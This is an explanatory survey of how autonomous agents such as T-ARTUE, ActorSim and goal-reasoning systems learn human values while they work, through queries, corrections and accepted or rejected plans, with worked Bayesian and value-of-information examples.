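# How autonomous agents learn human values during operation by asking and being corrected

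## What it means for an agent to learn values while it works

Some autonomous agents start work without a complete statement of what people want from them, and learn more as they work by asking questions, proposing plans and taking corrections. *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge* (Powell, Molineaux and Aha, 2011) gives an example from a US Navy training simulator, in which an agent controls a cargo ship with orders to deliver its load to a port. When signs of a storm appear, the agent has to seek shelter, hold its course or ask somebody what to do, because its orders do not mention storms. After the storm passes, the agent resumes its delivery, and a second ship calls for help. Nothing the agent has learned marks the call as important, so it sails on, and a person has to tell it afterwards that it should have gone to help.

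That correction can teach a narrow lesson (go to that ship, in that situation) or a broad one (this person puts lives ahead of deliveries). The broad lesson is far more useful because it also applies to a drifting yacht or a fire in the engine room, but it is much harder to learn from a few exchanges.

### Goals, preferences and values

*Iterative Goal Refinement for Robotics* (Roberts, Vattam and colleagues, 2014) defines a goal as a state of the world that an agent tries to reach or maintain. For example, "ship in harbour" is a goal. A preference is a person's ranking of particular options, such as sheltering tonight over sailing on. A value is something the person cares about across many choices, such as the safety of a crew, and it helps explain the ranking.

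Two operators can share a preference based on different values. One wants the ship kept in harbour to protect the crew, the other because seawater would ruin the cargo. Both order it to stay in during a storm, but they disagree about what to do when a distress call comes in. An agent that had stored only the order could not have predicted this disagreement. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a record of preferences leaves out much of what produced them.

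The distinction between values and preferences also shows up in how agents behave. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) compared language-model agents that used websites after being given either a value or a preference in their instructions. Agents with a value tended to reason about why an option served it before they clicked, while agents with a preference reasoned more procedurally. However, the experimenters wrote the values into the instructions, so the agents did not have to do the harder work of learning them.

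Many systems that try to learn values represent them as value weights, numbers that usually sum to 1 and represent how much each value counts, such as 0.7 for safety and 0.3 for punctuality. This assumes that the person would trade some of one value for enough of the other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable only in narrow tasks where people are willing to make such trades. Routing a cargo ship may be one of those tasks, as long as no lives are at stake.

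Most language models learn about human preferences before anyone uses them. People compare pairs of outputs, and developers fit a reward function (a rule that scores behaviour) to the comparisons, then train the model to score highly. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) repeats the common complaint that such methods treat preferences, and the unexamined values beneath them, as uniform and unchanging. In online learning, the agent learns from each exchange while it works, so its next decision already reflects that exchange. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) give the example of a household robot trained thoroughly in simulation. It still has to learn where its new owners keep things and which behaviour they dislike, because no general training could have taught it this.

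The drawback of learning online is that the agent can't choose which situations it learns from. A program with a stock of examples can ask about whichever one it would learn most from, but the ship's agent meets situations as they arise and knows nothing about later ones. As Powell and colleagues observe, it therefore makes sense for the agent to ask only about its current situation.

### Goal reasoning

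In *Goal Reasoning*, Aha (2018) defines goal reasoning as the process by which agents continually reason about the goals they are pursuing and may change them. He says this is worthwhile when the human operator is not always within reach and nobody could list in advance the right goal for every situation. With such a list, the agent could just look up its goal. Underwater vehicles, which can be out of contact for weeks, meet both conditions.

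The best-known scheme is goal-driven autonomy, which Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, introduced together with an agent named ARTUE. A planner gives the agent a sequence of actions and, with each action, an expectation of what the world should look like afterwards. While the agent carries out the plan it goes through four steps:

1. Detect a discrepancy. The agent compares its observations with its expectations. The plan assumed a calm sea, and the wind is rising.
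2. Explain it. The agent looks for a cause, here an approaching storm.
3. Generate a goal. From the situation, the discrepancy and the explanation, it forms a goal that would deal with the trouble: reach shelter.
4. Manage the pending goals. It sets the new goal beside the old one, decides which comes first and hands that one to the planner.

The first two steps are mostly matters of fact. A person's values come in at the third, where the agent decides how to respond to a storm, and at the fourth, where it ranks shelter against delivery. Aha describes a sea trial that illustrates this. An underwater vehicle was surveying part of Chesapeake Bay while the researchers simulated another vessel nearby. The vessel's engine noise and sonar pings were both discrepancies, and the agent explained both. Only the pings, which suggested that the vessel was hunting the vehicle, led the agent to form a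 new goal, to retreat to a safe point. When the pings stopped, it resumed the survey. In 25 simulated runs and in all six runs in the water, it responded as intended, following a rule and a priority of retreat over survey that the designers had written. An operator who badly needed the survey might have ranked the two differently, and the agent had no way to find out.

Values can also affect the earlier steps, through tolerances. Roberts and colleagues describe a vehicle that currents push off course. Leaving its preferred corridor breaks a soft constraint, which the vehicle should respect if it can, while leaving a wider box breaks a hard one. The width of the corridor depends on what somebody cares about, and so does the agent's choice between adjusting its expectations, repairing the plan, making a new one, postponing the goal or replacing it.

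People can supply an agent's values beforehand in several forms. ARTUE relied on rules from experts. An air-combat agent in Aha's survey scores its situation against several "desires", such as staying safe or disrupting the enemy, each weighted by how critical it is. In *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026), a language model is given a description of the agent's values and told, after each completed subgoal, to revise the rest of the plan so that it still serves them. T-ARTUE, the agent in Powell's storm example, instead learns from an expert which goals to choose.

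Aha calls goal reasoning "inherently dangerous if not properly constrained" and says online learning makes it harder to guarantee that an agent's goal changes match the operator's intent. A learning agent therefore needs a disciplined way to incorporate what the operator tells it.

### Belief, query, answer, update, action

Systems that learn values during operation differ widely in their components, but they mostly run the same loop. The agent holds a belief, meaning probabilities over what the person may want. It queries the person or proposes a plan. The person responds, and the agent updates its belief, then acts on it or asks again. Elicitation is the part of the loop that gets the person to reveal what they want.

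The agent's belief covers a hypothesis space, the set of goals or values it can consider. In older systems this is often a short list or a grid of possible weights. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the hypotheses as sentences, scores how well each fits the conversation so far, and adds or drops some as the conversation continues. Five hypotheses at a time were enough for the paper's question-answering tests.

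Responses come in several forms, which Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, bring under one idea. Whatever the person does, the agent treats it as a choice from a set of options and asks what each option would have meant for its own behaviour. Applied to the storm, the idea looks like this:

| Feedback | What the operator does | Options the agent assumes |
|---|---|---|
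| Answer | Replies "crew first" | Everything the operator might have said |
| Acceptance or rejection | Approves the plan to shelter | Approve or refuse |
| Comparison | Picks one of two routes on a screen | The two routes |
| Correction | Moves the destination to a nearer harbour | Every change the operator could have made |
| Observed choice | Steers another ship into port by hand | Every course open to that ship |

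Switching a robot off is also a choice the robot can learn from. The person could have left it running, so the robot should conclude that its intended trajectory, the sequence of situations and actions it was about to go through, was worse than stopping. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) puts ratings and descriptions into the same form.

The weak point is the last column, the options the person chose from. The agent knows these options when it asks for a comparison, because it displayed them, but it has to guess them when the person corrects it. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess spoils the inference. For example, the agent may conclude that an operator rejected the safest harbour when the operator had never heard of it.

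It also matters who starts the exchange. Metz and colleagues separate feedback that a person volunteers from feedback that the agent requests, and note that silence can count as agreement when the person was free to object. But silence is weak evidence of agreement when approval is automatic. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default asks users to approve each action. New users turned on automatic approval for all actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 earlier sessions did so in more than 40%. Users who do this are hardly making a choice about each action, so an agent that treated every automatic approval as a choice would draw the wrong lessons about their values.

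### How one answer changes the belief

To turn a response into a new belief, the agent needs an assumption about how people respond. The usual one is the noisy-rational model: people usually choose what is better for them, and err more often when the difference is small. In symbols,

$$P(c \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r_\theta(c))}{\sum_{c'} \exp(\beta\, r_\theta(c'))}$$

Here θ is one hypothesis about what the person wants, and r_θ(c) is how good option c would be if that hypothesis were true. The sum runs over all the options the person had. The rationality parameter β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always pick the best option. The agent multiplies its old probability for each hypothesis by the probability of the observed response under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

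Suppose the ship's agent considers two hypotheses and gives each a probability of 0.5. Under A, the operator puts the crew's safety ahead of arriving on time, and under B, the reverse. The agent proposes to shelter, and accepting is worth 1 more than rejecting if A is true and 1 less if B is true. With β = 1, an operator of type A accepts with probability e/(e + 1), about 0.73, and an operator of type B with probability 1/(1 + e), about 0.27.

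The operator accepts. The new probability of A is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.73}{0.5 \times 0.73 + 0.5 \times 0.27} \approx 0.73$$

A second acceptance raises the probability of A to about 0.88. Each acceptance multiplies the odds of A by e, about 2.7, and each rejection divides them by e, so one of each leaves the probability unchanged.

The result depends heavily on β, which sets how much each answer counts and which the designers choose before anyone has answered. A single acceptance would have moved A to 0.95 if they had set β to 3, and to 0.52 if they had set it to 0.1. The calculation also treats the second acceptance as new evidence, which is wrong if the operator was approving out of habit. It also leaves out the possibility that the operator likes the harbour because fuel is cheap there. The agent would still arrive at 0.88 for A in that case, because A and B are the only explanations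 it considers.

Real systems run the same calculation over many more hypotheses. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses this calculation to infer the weights in a reward function from demonstrations, comparisons and uses of the off switch. The reward function scores a trajectory by multiplying each of its features by a weight and adding up the results. The formula for the inference is appealing partly because it assumes little. Jeon and colleagues derive it as the least committal description of a person who settles for options that fall short of the best by some average amount. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that the model allows only for random errors, while human errors are systematic, with causes that include framing and loss aversion. The evidence about people, covered later, bears on how much this matters.

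### When a question is worth its cost

Questions take up the person's time, and a storm may not wait for the reply. Decision theorists have had a way to price them since the 1950s and 1960s, and Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language-model agents. Write V(b) for what the agent expects from its best action under belief b. The value of a question q is then

$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_{y} P(y \mid q, b)\, V(b_y) - V(b)$$

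where y runs over the possible answers and b_y is the belief after hearing y. The agent asks only if this exceeds the cost of asking.

In the ship example, suppose sheltering has a value of 1 if A is true and 0 if B is true, and sailing on has a value of 0 if A is true and 1 if B is true. The agent starts with a probability of 0.5 for each hypothesis, so either action has an expected value of 0.5. If it first proposes sheltering and waits for a reply, either reply raises its probability for one of the hypotheses to 0.73. Acting on that hypothesis has an expected value of 0.73, so asking first adds 0.23.

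Suppose the operator has accepted twice, so that A is at 0.88. A third acceptance would raise it to 0.95, and a rejection would lower it to 0.73. The agent would shelter in either case, so a third question is worth nothing, even though the reply would on average leave the agent more certain. A question is worth asking only if some possible answer would change what the agent does. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states this rule and adds that an answer may also change what the agent has authority to do, so a "yes" can be useful when the agent already knows the best course but may not take it alone. Asking may also be worthwhile as a courtesy, which the formula leaves out.

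Many systems don't estimate the value of each question and simply ask until their uncertainty drops below some threshold. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the two approaches on ambiguous factual questions, where the agent had to find out which meaning the user intended. Methods that aimed to reduce uncertainty gave answers nearly as good as those of an agent that estimated each question's value, but with one of the language models they asked between 1.3 and 2.8 times as many questions. A threshold also doesn't account for stakes. In a guessing game used by Dong and colleagues, naming the right animal earned 1 point and naming the right disease earned 10, so the same doubt justified more questions about the disease. Across their four tasks, which included predicting a traveller's choice of flight from five earlier choices, the value-of-information agent matched or beat the best hand-tuned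 alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

An agent has less need to ask before acting when a person can easily correct its mistakes, because it can learn what the person wants from the correction. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues allowed users to correct an answer after receiving it, their agent asked less beforehand, and it needed fewer clarifications in total, corrections included, than the other methods in the comparison. In the ship example, this favours turning towards harbour, which somebody can easily reverse by radio, over setting a course into the storm, which is harder to reverse.

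The same agent did well at cooking tasks in a simulated household, where each user had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56 to 59% of each user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to decide when to ask, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also scored about six points higher than a policy of always asking. However, language models simulated the users in these tests, and the experimenters chose the penalty for asking a question. How much an interruption disrupts a real person depends partly on when it comes, and *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) points out that the theoretical frameworks predict that timing matters but don't measure its effect.

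Both of these agents also look only one question ahead, which can make them undervalue asking. After the first acceptance, A is at 0.73. One rejection would bring the agent back to 0.5, which gives it no reason to prefer sailing on, so by the formula the next question is worth nothing. Two rejections in a row would change its course, and being able to ask two questions is worth about 0.09. But an agent that looks only one question ahead never asks the first, however small the burden of asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is short-sighted in this way and leave looking further ahead to future work.

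Agents in everyday use do stop to ask questions. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. When it stopped, it was offering a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and clarifying a vague request in 13%. Anthropic cautions that the agent may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking needless questions. Extra reasoning does not seem to fix this. In question-answering tests by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, ordinary reasoning models asked for very few clarifications when their reasoning effort was set above low. They appeared to use the extra reasoning to word a better answer to a request whose meaning they had guessed.

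## Teaching an agent which goals to pursue

ARTUE could not respond to situations that its hand-written rules did not cover. To build T-ARTUE, Powell and colleagues kept ARTUE's planner and its method of explaining discrepancies but removed the rules, so the new agent starts with no knowledge of which goals to choose and relies on an expert to provide it.

### T-ARTUE: learning from cases

The agent and the expert have three kinds of exchange. In a goal query, the agent shows the expert a description of the current situation and a list of the goal types its planner can handle, and the expert names a goal. At the first signs of a storm, for example, the expert might name the goal of having ship 1 sheltered. In a confirmation query, the agent presents general rules it has worked out, such as "if there are storm signs, shelter ship 1", and the expert marks any that are correct. The expert starts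 the third kind, criticism, after a run ends. The agent lists the situations it met and the goals it chose, and the expert points out mistakes and supplies better goals. For example, the expert might point out that the agent should have answered a distress call it sailed past.

The agent stores each new answer as a case. A case records the problem (the situation, the discrepancy and the agent's explanation) as 40 to 70 simple facts, such as the presence of storm signs or the position of a helicopter. It also records the solution, which is a goal and its intensity, a fixed level for how much achieving the goal matters. Intensity is the closest thing T-ARTUE has to a value, but each intensity applies to one goal in one situation. If the expert gives a high intensity to sheltering one crew and to rescuing another, the agent stores two cases with no link between them.

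Each fact in a case has a weight, which starts at 1. When the agent meets a new discrepancy, it compares its situation with every stored case by working out how much of the case's weight lies on facts that hold again:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{weight of the stored facts that hold now}}{\text{total weight of the stored facts}}$$

A second formula adjusts this figure for intensity, within limits, so that a serious case that matches poorly can't override a mild one that matches well. The agent then retrieves the goal of the most similar case. It consults the expert with a probability of 1 minus the similarity, and always asks when its memory is empty.

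Suppose the agent stores the first storm as a case with 50 facts. By the second storm, the ships and aircraft have moved, and only 20 of those facts are true again. Ignoring intensity, the similarity is 20/50, or 0.4, so the agent has a 60% chance of asking. At this stage, the storm signs count no more than the helicopter's position.

Once the agent has at least three cases with the same goal, it can use a standard data-mining algorithm to find the largest sets of facts that occur together in three or more cases. It turns these sets into rules for the expert to confirm. If storm signs were all the storms had in common, the agent proposes the rule about storm signs and shelter. If the expert rejects every proposed rule, they have to name a goal and an intensity instead, which gives the agent another case.

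A confirmed rule changes the weights in every case that matches it. The agent moves each fact's weight in small steps towards the proportion of confirmed rules that contain the fact. If the storm rule is the only one, the target is 1 for the storm signs and 0 for every other fact. Suppose the other 49 weights have fallen to 0.01 when a new storm arrives, and the same 20 facts hold, including the storm signs. The similarity is now 1.19/1.49, or 0.80, and the chance of a query has dropped from 60% to 20%.

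The expert can also correct the weights through criticism. Powell and colleagues give the example of an agent that seeks shelter because of both the storm signs and the helicopter's two coordinates. The agent has chosen the right goal, but partly for the wrong reasons, so it would choose badly if the helicopter were somewhere else. The expert tells it that only the storm signs matter, and the agent makes a rule from this and uses it to adjust its weights.

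The agent can fail to ask when it should in situations that look familiar. Its chance of asking depends mainly on how unusual the situation looks, and hardly on how much the answer would improve its decision. It also compares situations using only the facts in the stored case, so a new fact does not by itself lower the similarity. After the storm has passed, the sea and the ships may look much as they did the last time the agent resumed its delivery, and the new distress call does not make the agent more likely to ask.

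### How T-ARTUE performed

Powell and colleagues tested the agent in two scenarios. Sub Hunt involved a ship in distress, submarines and mines, while Iceberg involved a fast-approaching storm, a forming iceberg and a sinking ship. Simulated experts answered the agent's queries. In each scenario the agent trained for 30 trials with randomly generated conditions, and the researchers repeated the training 10 times. They compared the agent's performance with that of ARTUE, which used hand-written rules.

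T-ARTUE reached 90% of ARTUE's performance after 5 trials in Sub Hunt and 15 in Iceberg, and stayed at that level. It made 26.9 queries on average in Sub Hunt and 11.2 in Iceberg. It made 90% of its Iceberg queries in the first ten trials, but kept asking throughout in Sub Hunt, even though it learned faster there. Powell and colleagues left the cause for future research. The simulated expert also criticised every mistake in these runs, so the number of queries understates how much help the agent had.

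The researchers then made the expert less attentive, so that it noticed each mistake with a probability of 0.6, 0.2 or 0. The agent learned more slowly with less criticism but ended up almost as good. Without any criticism, it sometimes failed catastrophically because it had made a wrong assumption early on that its queries could not correct. An agent that asks mostly about unfamiliar situations is unlikely to ask about one for which it has already stored the wrong goal.

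Matching ARTUE's performance shows that the agent can learn, from answers and criticism, roughly what experts had written down as rules. That could save a lot of engineering work, but it is only weak evidence that the agent learned what an operator cares about. If the hand-written rules were poor, an agent with a perfect score would have reproduced their faults. The agent was also trained and tested in the same two scenarios, so one that had learned only "go to ship 2 when it calls" could score as well as one that had learned to put lives first. The simulated experts were also easier to learn from than people, who get tired and change their minds about what matters.

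### ActorSim: learning from interruptions

T-ARTUE needs several cases to guess an expert's reason for a decision, even though the expert could have stated it the first time. In *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules*, Brameld, Castro and colleagues (2024) built a system in which the trainer states the reason. They extended ActorSim, a goal reasoning toolkit from the US Naval Research Laboratory, and used it to run the emergency services of a simulated city after an earthquake. A command centre gathers reports from ambulances, fire engines and police vehicles and assigns them goals.

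The system first formulates a goal, such as digging out a buried person, and selects it if a suitable crew is available. It then expands the goal into one or more plans, commits to one of them and dispatches it to the crew. As events come in, it checks whether the crew has achieved the goal or the plan has failed. After a failure, it can try another plan, defer the goal until conditions improve or drop it. The trainer can intervene during formulation and selection, when the system decides which goals are worth pursuing and which come first.

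The system turns the trainer's corrections into ripple-down rules, which researchers originally designed so that pathologists could teach a computer to interpret blood tests. Ripple-down rules are if-then rules that can have exceptions, which can have their own exceptions. The system stores each rule with a cornerstone case, a copy of the situation that led the trainer to add the rule.

At the start, the only rule about people is to form no goal. Suppose a building collapses on a firefighter and the system does nothing. The trainer corrects it as follows:

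1. The trainer pauses the simulation. If they noticed the mistake late, they rewind to the moment when it happened, so that the system records the right situation.
2. They select the firefighter on the map and assign the goal of digging them out.
3. The system lists the firefighter's properties: buried, injured and a member of the emergency services. The trainer selects the property that justifies the goal, which is "buried".
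4. The system adds an exception, "if the person is buried, dig them out", and stores the firefighter's record as its cornerstone case. From the next time step, it forms this goal for every buried person, including civilians.

The trainer's choice in step 3 determines how broadly the lesson applies. If they had also selected "member of the emergency services", the system would have kept ignoring buried civilians.

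Suppose the system later sends a crew to dig out somebody who has died, while injured people are waiting. The trainer objects, and the system displays the dead person's record next to the firefighter's. Both people are buried, but one is dead and the other injured. The trainer picks out that difference, and the system adds an exception to the exception:

```
form no goal
    except if the person is buried: dig them out
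        except if the person is dead: form no goal
```

The injured firefighter still gets help, because the new rule applies only to the dead. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies the technique to advice for a learning agent. It explains that the technique is easy to use because people only have to consider how the current case differs from the cornerstone case, and can ignore the rest of the rules.

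Some evidence suggests that people keep up this kind of teaching. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011) examined several years of user logs from Pacific Knowledge Systems, a company that sells ripple-down rule systems. Experts kept adding knowledge for years, and they could add it very quickly no matter how large or old their collection was. These experts had chosen the technique for their work, and the study doesn't show whether experts in other fields would do the same.

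A separate set of rules ranks goals. By default, no goal takes precedence over another. The trainer selects two goals, such as rescuing a civilian and scouting a building, and indicates that the rescue comes first. The system generalises from these two goals to their types and adds an exception that any rescue comes before any scouting. It can then interrupt an ambulance that is scouting and send it to a rescue.

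The trainer also ranked clearing roads and fighting fires above scouting, but never had to choose between rescues and firefighting, because only ambulances could perform rescues and only fire engines could fight fires. The test therefore did not include choices in which one crew could prevent either of two losses, which would have revealed the most about the trainer's values.

The order in which the system checks its rules can also create a priority by accident. The trainer wanted crews to fight every fire that had not yet destroyed a building. But under the published rules, the system checks whether anyone has scouted a building before it checks whether the building is burning, so a burning building that nobody has scouted gets a scouting goal.

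Brameld and colleagues created the first rules in a small test city and then loaded them into two much larger ones:

| | Test city | Kobe | Montreal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians | 5 | 200 | 100 |
| Emergency service agents | 3 | 90 | 36 |
| Buildings | 37 | 757 | 927 |
| Roads | 58 | 1,602 | 3,059 |
| Goals created | 99 | 1,305 | 1,380 |
| Change to the rules | First set | One road rule added | None |

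In the test city, the trainer wanted crews to clear a blocked road only if an emergency service had asked for it. In Kobe, the trainer added a rule to also clear blocked roads where civilians were trapped. The combined rules then worked in Montreal without changes.

"Worked" here means that the system assigned goals to the crews and carried out the commands. Brameld and colleagues do not report how many civilians survived, how the learned rules compared with hand-written ones or how much of the trainer's time the learned rules took. They estimate that the system can manage at least ten times as many goals as before, but it could do so and still choose bad ones. The system took 1 to 10 seconds to respond, whereas the competition that the simulator comes from allows one second. Its radio links were also more reliable than the competition's. The lack of corrections in Montreal may mean that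 the rules were good, or that the trainer missed mistakes among 36 agents and 927 buildings.

### Who starts the correction

An agent that asks can get an answer before it acts, and the person doesn't have to watch it. But it asks only when something makes it doubt its choice. A person who watches can catch mistakes the agent has no reason to suspect, though often too late to prevent them. T-ARTUE's expert offers criticism only after the run, when the ship in distress has already gone without help. The failures without criticism suggest that queries alone are not enough. Powell and colleagues did not test an agent that receives criticism but never asks.

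Relying on a trainer to watch the agent also has limits. ActorSim's trainer sees only what the crews have reported, so the trainer cannot object when the system neglects someone no crew has found. Once the trainer intervenes, the system reduces their work by showing them an old case and asking only for the relevant difference from the current one. ActorSim therefore combines correction by a person with a question from the agent.

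ActorSim discards one piece of information, which is when the trainer stepped in. It treats the delay as a nuisance and lets the trainer rewind past it. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, instead used the timing as evidence. They studied people who take hold of a robot arm while it is moving and guide it to where it should go. First they trained a model to predict when a person would intervene, given the arm's planned path and the correct goal. The model used seven features of the motion, including how directly the arm was heading for the goal. They then used the model in reverse, to infer the goal from the timing:

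$$P(g \mid t, \xi) \propto P(t \mid g, \xi)$$

Here g is a possible goal, t is the moment when the person intervened and ξ is the planned path. The formula treats all goals as equally likely beforehand. If the arm is moving smoothly towards the left-hand cup and the person immediately grabs the arm, that cup is probably not the goal.

Timing helped the robot infer the goal early, from where the person took hold of the arm and the direction of their first push. It added little once the robot could infer the goal more precisely from where the person let go. Because the goals were positions in space, the study doesn't show that timing would reveal anything about a person's values.

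When people intervene also depends on what they think of the robot. Wang and colleagues report that in their earlier work, people tended to intervene sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when the robot seemed more competent. An agent that treated every interruption as proof of a mistake might therefore learn more false lessons as it improved.

### When the supervisor has said only part of what they want

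T-ARTUE and ActorSim both need a person nearby while they learn. *Hybrid Goal Selection and Planning in a Goal Reasoning Agent Using Partially Specified Preferences* (Floyd, Roberts and Aha, 2018) considers an agent that speaks to its supervisor before a mission and then has no contact until the debriefing. The supervisor tells the agent only some of their preferences. The supervisor may leave out safety because they expect no danger, leave out something else because they have never thought about it, or withhold information from a new agent they don't yet trust. Their instructions may also be inexact, such as "drive slowly" when they mean less than 40 km/h.

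The agent estimates the utility of a goal from its expected effect on four factors: time, the agent's own safety, information and humanitarian assistance. It scores each effect as 1 if the goal should help, −1 if it should do harm and 0 if it should make no difference. The estimate is then

$$\text{utility} = C_1 f_1 p_1 + C_2 f_2 p_2 + C_3 f_3 p_3 + C_4 f_4 p_4$$

where each f is an effect, each p is the importance that the supervisor gave to that factor, from 0 to 1, and each C is a constant chosen by the designers.

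For a missing preference, Floyd and colleagues suggest either ignoring the factor or filling in a fixed value. The choice can change what the agent does. Suppose the supervisor says only that time has low importance and humanitarian assistance has high importance. The agent reads these as 0.1 and 0.9, and all the constants are 1. The four optional goals in the experiment then come out as follows:

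| Goal | Time | Safety | Information | Assistance | Utility if missing preferences count as 0 | Utility if they count as 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispose of a dangerous device | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Talk to someone who may know something | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Investigate a suspicious place | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Take a detour round a damaged path | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.4 |

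The agent keeps an optional goal only if its utility is above zero. If it ignores missing preferences, it rejects the detour and may drive over the damaged path. If it fills in 0.5 for each missing preference, it considers the detour. The supervisor has said nothing about safety in either case, so the designers have in effect decided for them by choosing how the agent handles missing preferences.

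Goals that pass this test go to a planner. Orders from the supervisor are normally hard goals, which every valid plan must achieve. The agent's own goals are soft, and the planner includes them only when their utility justifies the extra actions. Because it plans for all the goals together, it can include a goal of modest utility that lies close to the route to a better one.

In 25 experiments of 1,000 missions each, the researchers gave the supervisor four random preferences and told the agent anywhere from none to all of them, each as LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH. The agent's mean score was 30,693. A version that first removed every goal without a clearly high utility scored 4,136, one that treated every goal as compulsory scored 2,375, and one that pursued only its original order scored −3,442.

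These figures are good evidence for choosing goals and plans together. They don't show how much worse the agent did because it lacked some of the supervisor's preferences, since Floyd and colleagues did not include an agent that knew them all. The scoring also used the same kind of formula as the agent, with the supervisor's true preferences filled in, so every simulated supervisor had preferences that the agent could represent. The agent also learned nothing from one mission to the next. Floyd and colleagues suggest that it could combine what the supervisor said before different missions with their evaluations afterwards, and ask why their preferences had changed.

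### When no rule fits

An agent could also lose contact with people permanently. Addison (2024), in *la VIDA*, imagines a household robot stranded on a desert island, still working but with no house to clean. Addison proposes giving such a robot its own values. The robot's profile contains roles, beliefs, personality traits and the ten basic values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, each rated from −1 to 1. The robot in the experiment was rated 1 for achievement, 0.75 for conformity, 0.25 for benevolence and −1 for hedonism. Each possible goal is rated on the same scales, and the robot favours useful goals that suit its profile. Its motivation changes with its record of successes, failures and frustrations.

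Over 100 runs, the robot with this motivation system accumulated more utility than a version without it, but the comparison was uneven. The version without it was in the family home and had three possible goals, worth 4, 10 and 13 utility. The motivated version was on the island and had the same three plus exploring (6), farming (16) and cooking (17). Choosing at random and always succeeding would have averaged 9 per goal at home and 11 on the island. Addison also generated the goals' ratings at random, including farming's −0.76 for benevolence, and calls the results "far from conclusive". Even with better results, the robot would be following values that its designer chose and its own experience adjusted, with no person to correct them.

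A more common difficulty is that the agent's rules conflict. Jones, Wray and Laird (2025), in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, argue that neither training nor careful rule-writing can remove all such conflicts in advance. They propose that an agent should recognise that a conflict is new, identify its type and look for relevant information. It should then compare possible courses of action and check that the one it chooses resolves the conflict. To find out what an agent would need to know to do this, they worked through scenarios with a simulated naval drone ship.

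In one scenario, pirates attack four merchant ships at once, and the drone ship can reach only one of them. A priority rule like ActorSim's can't choose between the attacks, because all four call for the same duty. The agent has to treat the duty as a matter of degree and work out where it can do the most good. In 1,000 simulations, it prevented the most ransom when it combined each ship's ransom value with the chance of arriving in time, rather than going to the nearest or most valuable ship. But the researchers also measured success in ransom, and an operator who cared more about the crews would want a different calculation.

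In a variation on the scenario, command sends a memo reporting that more merchant ships now have water cannons. An agent that cannot take this into account may protect ships that could have defended themselves. The agent also has to judge the source, since the same claim should carry less weight in a random social media post.

Some conflicts disappear when the agent finds another way to act. In another scenario, the drone ship has to stop a pirate attack and also inspect an unidentified object drifting through the shipping lane. It sends a small aerial drone to mark the object with a beacon, goes after the pirates and leaves the inspection for later. To think of this, the agent needs to know that it can use the aerial drone for more than its usual job of tracking lifeboats.

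Jones and colleagues derive seven types of knowledge from their scenarios. They judge that existing goal reasoning systems fully cover two of them, an up-to-date model of the situation and an assessment of how reliable information is. They found no goal reasoning system that chooses its strategy based on the kind of conflict, but they still consider goal reasoning a good place to start. They assume that the agent already has access to the relevant knowledge and do not address how it would learn it. They also did not study what people would decide in these scenarios, and relied on the answers being fairly obvious.

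One of their scenarios shows why a person's values can be hard to reduce to weights. The drone ship has urgent orders to return to port. When it is 20 nautical miles away, it discovers that a sailor fell overboard somewhere between 5 and 15 miles back. It has enough fuel to go back about 10 miles and still reach port. Jones and colleagues simulated 1,000 such incidents with different weights for the rescue and the return, and different safety margins for fuel. Some combinations seemed well balanced but sometimes made the ship turn for home after it had spotted the sailor.

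People generally regard rescue as a duty once they have seen the person in danger. Jones and colleagues therefore tried a policy in which the ship turned back when fuel ran low unless it had spotted the sailor. This policy performed nearly as well overall and never abandoned a sailor in sight. A fixed weight for rescue cannot produce it, because the sighting changes how much the rescue matters. A ripple-down rule could easily express it as "return when fuel is low, except if the sailor is in sight." But a system like ActorSim would normally learn that exception only after a trainer had seen a ship turn away from a sailor in the water.

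## Inferring what matters from accepted and rejected plans

The experts who taught T-ARTUE and ActorSim named the right goal, and sometimes the reason for it. People who supervise an agent often say much less and only accept or reject its plan. In *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022) built a game to find out how much robots can learn about a person's priorities from such answers during a single mission.

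### The Scout Exploration Game

A human commander sends three robot scouts across a map of 20 by 20 tiles, from a base in one corner to a destination in the opposite corner. Each tile may hold a device, and nobody knows what is there until a scout comes close. The scouts can pursue four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious circuits that may be bombs, exploring the map and collecting resources (gold bricks). These goals conflict, since a scout that stops for gold arrives later.

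The team's score depends on four value weights, one for each goal, which only the commander knows. A commander with most of the weight on time wants the scouts to walk past the gold, but cannot tell them so or steer them. The commander can only accept or reject what they propose. One round goes as follows:

1. The scouts update their map and choose the team plan that scores best under their current estimate of the weights.
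2. Each scout proposes its part of the plan, which the commander sees as a path on the map.
3. The commander accepts or rejects each of the three proposals, which makes eight possible combinations of answers.
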